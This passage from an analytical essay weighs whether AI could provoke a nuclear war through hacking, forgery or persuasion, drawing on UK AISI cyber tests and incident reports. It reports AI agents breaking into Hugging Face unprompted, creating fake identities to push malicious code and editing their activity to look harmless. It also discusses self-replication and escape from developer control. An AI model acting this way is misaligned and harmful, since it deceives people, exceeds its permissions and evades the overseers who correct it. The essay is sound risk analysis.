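The December result is the most important, because AISI had not planted a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and a typical one took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help. AISI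 called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and nobody, human or AI, responded to the alarms the models set off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that one important Windows protection was also off and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organization today or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

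A missile warning network would be a much harder target. The models in AISI's tests began with a connection to the network they were attacking, whereas military warning systems use dedicated lines that an outsider can't reach directly over the internet. Isolation isn't perfect protection, since the Stuxnet program damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 even though the plant's control systems had no internet connection. But most experts think the American and Israeli governments created Stuxnet and took years to do it. Warning centres also have crews on duty day and night, while AISI's early ranges had no defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts.

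A forger who broke in would also have to fake a believable attack, with missiles that appeared at the right times and places and that satellites, radars and several command posts all seemed to confirm. AISI's ranges don't measure whether a model could do this, and its test ended when the model gained control of a group of computers. In 1979 and 1980, false data got onto American warning screens without any hacker, and officers rejected it because the sensors showed nothing. The details a forger would need are secret, so a model would have had little chance to learn them, and it couldn't rehearse on the real system.

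AI is probably still far from being able to deceive a warning network, but its hacking ability is improving fast. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a February estimate that the length of hacking task the best models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The institute's estimate three months earlier was eight months. The models it tested that spring did better than either trend predicted. These trends measure performance on short, self-contained tasks, so they are not a sound basis for predicting when AI could deceive a warning network.

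### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-known case of AI agents attacking a real organization took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, when some of the agents OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download. Nobody had told them to do so.

A plotter could also run many agents at once to search for weaknesses in many places and prepare the details that make a deception convincing, such as matching documents and invented witnesses.

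This is weak evidence about military networks. Hugging Face exists to exchange files with strangers over the internet, so it can't isolate itself from the internet the way a missile warning network can. The agents also weren't trying to convince anyone that a military attack was under way.

AI has helped people attack governments too. According to The Jakarta Post, AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, took some of its online services down for days. These attacks are closer to the subject because the victims were governments, but the benefits department, unlike a nuclear command system, has to let millions of people log in.

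### False identities and false blame

A forged message is a much easier trigger. The man who called President Zardari in 2008 apparently needed only a mobile phone, and an AI system with a cloned voice and an internet connection could make a similar call. The hard part is reaching someone important and keeping them deceived long enough to matter.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) contains the clearest public example of AI agents deceiving real people without instructions to do so. In July 2026 the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

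In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It researched the volunteers who ran the project, created several fake identities and used them to press one volunteer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The volunteer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

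AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led agents to conclude wrongly that they had to go outside the challenge's limits to solve it. But agents behaved this way in runs without the mistake too. AISI couldn't tell when an agent understood that it was dealing with real people, which is important for judging whether a model would knowingly deceive a government.

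Newer models may be more inclined to do this. AISI (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. No real people were targeted, so the test measures how often the model attempts such an attack, not how often people fall for it.

The July agent failed against a volunteer who had no staff or intelligence service. A foreign ministry has both, and it can also check with the supposed caller on an official line. An AI could try many officials and would need only one to be careless, as Zardari's staff apparently were. But while a volunteer programmer deals with strangers all the time, a stranger has no standing to threaten war, so the AI would have to impersonate a particular official. Somebody in the government receiving the threat would know how to reach the real one.

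An AI staging a false flag to start a war between India and Pakistan would have to hide its own role and also leave evidence that pointed convincingly to one of them. None of the published incidents involved an attempt to frame a government, and the agents weren't especially good at hiding. In AISI's case, an agent set off the alarm by using a network that conceals the source of internet traffic. Another agent offered to work with other agents in public messages that later agents found and investigators could read.

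Attribution still took much longer than a missile's flight. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI took until 20 July to find that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic also reported four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet because of a misconfiguration, although its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access. The earliest happened in April, but Anthropic first disclosed such breaches at the end of July. It then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

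The companies could work out what had happened because they kept records of what their models did. In a crisis, such records could clear an innocent government if the company found them in time and the accuser believed them. The new line between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents would be an obvious way to pass them on. But there might be no such records if a copy of the model was running on stolen or rented computers outside its developer's control.

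A correct trace could also lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose that Chinese investigators traced an intrusion into their military networks to an American company's model, running in an American data centre. They would have identified the source correctly, but they might well think that the American government had directed it. An AI might cast suspicion on its host country without trying to, much as stolen uranium could cast suspicion on the country it was stolen from.

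### Persuading a government to strike

AI systems can change people's minds in experiments. An AISI study published in *Science* in December 2025 tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

A trade-off between persuasion and accuracy would hurt a forger. Participants in an experiment have little reason to check each claim, but a defence ministry can look for the troops or missiles a message describes. The people in the study had also agreed to take part, and only their political opinions were at stake. A president deciding whether to launch would also hear from advisers, warning officers and perhaps the rival leader, while the AI might get one short call.

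Greater persuasiveness helps most when the AI has a long time with someone who has few other sources of information. It could spend months befriending a mid-level official or feeding stories to journalists, and that might worsen relations between two countries. But a leader would still be far from the 60 or 95 percent certainty of attack in the earlier threshold examples. An AI that already advised the leader would be much better placed, but it would have that role only because a government had given it one.

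After a first strike, an AI could add little. The rival's leaders would be responding to real explosions, and they would choose between a limited reply and a general war. A plotter might go on forging messages to stop the two governments from reassuring each other. No published test closely resembles that situation.

### An AI compared with a human plotter

The inequality for a third party's motive, p × (G − H) > q × C, also applies to an AI. The gain G is then how much the war would advance the outcome that the system's behaviour works towards, and the system need not have feelings or ambition.

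An AI differs most from a state in the cost of punishment, C, because it has no cities or population to retaliate against. Its developer could shut it down or retrain it, but a model about to be replaced anyway would lose little, like Kahn's desperate small state.

The harm from the war, H, would be much greater for an AI than it first appears. AI systems need electricity, cooling, spare chips and people to maintain them. According to The Sociable, the RAND team judged that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down if a pandemic killed enough people. A large nuclear war would also destroy power grids and factories, and the United States, which has many of the biggest data centres, would be a target in most of the wars Cold War strategists worried about. A war in South Asia would leave more of this infrastructure standing, but it could still disrupt the trade that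 supplies chips.

It is also hard to see what an AI would gain from a nuclear war. A system trying to escape human control would be killing the people who keep it running, and a serious crisis that distracted officials might be more useful to it. The July agents suggest that a system pursuing some unrelated goal might harm outsiders without regard to the consequences. But an agent that breaks into a company to pass a test has no reason to go on once it has passed, and it would have to take many more steps to end up forging a nuclear attack by accident.

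An AI could make far more attempts than a human group, because running another copy costs little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A thousand attempts would then have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But now suppose that each attempt also has a 5 percent chance of exposing the plot, after which everyone is on guard. The chance that success comes before exposure is

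0.001 / (0.001 + 0.05)

or about 2 percent, however many copies are running. Scale helps a lot with attempts that leave no trace, such as searching public software for weaknesses. It helps much less with calls to presidents.

Copies of an AI model are better conspirators than people in one way, because nobody can bribe or frighten them into confessing. But they tend to behave alike, so investigators who catch one learn what the others are likely to do.

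An AI's greatest advantage might be patience, since it could watch several pairs of rivals for years and act only during a crisis. But developers currently replace their models within months, so to wait that long, a model would have to get copies of itself running outside its developer's computers and keep paying for them. RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in April 2025, found that models of the time could rent computers and perform many of the other steps, but struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably. Newer models would probably do better.

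### People using AI

A person with an AI tool doesn't have the same problems, because he already has a motive and can travel, meet accomplices and wait as long as he likes. The AI would supply the skilled labour that small groups usually lack. This weakens the earlier reassurance that the people with the least to lose from a nuclear war were also the least able to cause one.

In their study of smaller conflicts and catastrophic terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues judged it likely or probable that this kind of help from AI would increase both the number of attacks and their chance of success. Their reason was that an attacker gets the flexibility of human guidance while keeping the secrecy of working alone. They were less sure that attacks would become more severe, since help with planning doesn't remove the physical obstacles. A catalytic plot based on forged messages wouldn't face most of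 those obstacles, because the nuclear powers would cause the destruction themselves.

The tools are also becoming easier to get. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's supervision. AISI (2026) found that the best of them were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months in 2025. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so an open model with similar skills would appear between January and April 2027 if the same gap held. AISI warned against assuming this, because its measurements didn't show whether open models would match the large jumps of spring 2026.

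Governments would gain less from AI than private groups would, since the most capable governments already employ skilled hackers and forgers. Governments avoid provoking a nuclear war because of what they would lose, and AI does little to change that. It might make a government more confident that nobody would trace the plot, but if several governments had equally good tools, investigators would have them too.

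No AI has yet done as much to provoke fighting between two nuclear states by deception as one man apparently did in 2008. If the investigators were right, Omar Saeed Sheikh impersonated a minister from a prison cell. Someone trying the same hoax today could use AI to imitate the minister's voice, write a supporting leak in fluent Hindi or English, and send both governments consistent messages, but a call back to the minister would still expose it.

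### Which routes are open

An AI acting alone has almost no way to cause a real nuclear explosion, and AI would give a private group little help with the hardest part of causing one. For now, neither an AI acting alone nor a small group using one seems able to put false data into a major power's missile warning system. The main reason is that they would have to deceive independent sensors at the same moment. The difficulty of hacking matters less, and it has looked smaller with each of AISI's tests. This judgement is less certain for countries with fewer sensors, because their officers would have less to check false data against.

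A modestly capable AI could forge messages and disguise cyberattacks. AI can already write, make phone calls, invent identities and break into some networks, and a person using an AI can do the same. These methods could plausibly cause an alert, a troop movement or an angry public statement, but the AI would have to rely on the two governments to escalate from there to a nuclear strike.

How likely the nuclear powers are to fight depends mostly on whether they are already in a crisis. Even if an AI could produce a trigger that always worked and that everybody noticed, the invented figures given earlier for the remaining steps imply that it would start a war only one time in a million on an ordinary day, but one time in eight in a crisis. Better AI mainly improves the early steps, which adds little to the risk of war until something else has made the later steps likely.

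Crises are common enough for this to matter. India and Pakistan have had a serious one about every five years, in 1999, 2001–2002, 2008, 2019 and 2025. Kempkey and colleagues note that 61 conflicts involving at least one state were active in 2024, the most since records began in 1946, and that India and Pakistan now have opposing great powers behind them for the first time. They also expect AI to give leaders less time to decide and to make information less reliable, so the technology that helps a forger could also give him more opportunities.

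The worst case would probably combine a forgery with a real event. After a massacre like the one in Kashmir in April 2025, with India and Pakistan already firing missiles at each other, a false report that one army was preparing its nuclear weapons would reach leaders who half expected it. Pakistan might then load warheads onto its missiles as a precaution, and India might see these real preparations in its own satellite images.
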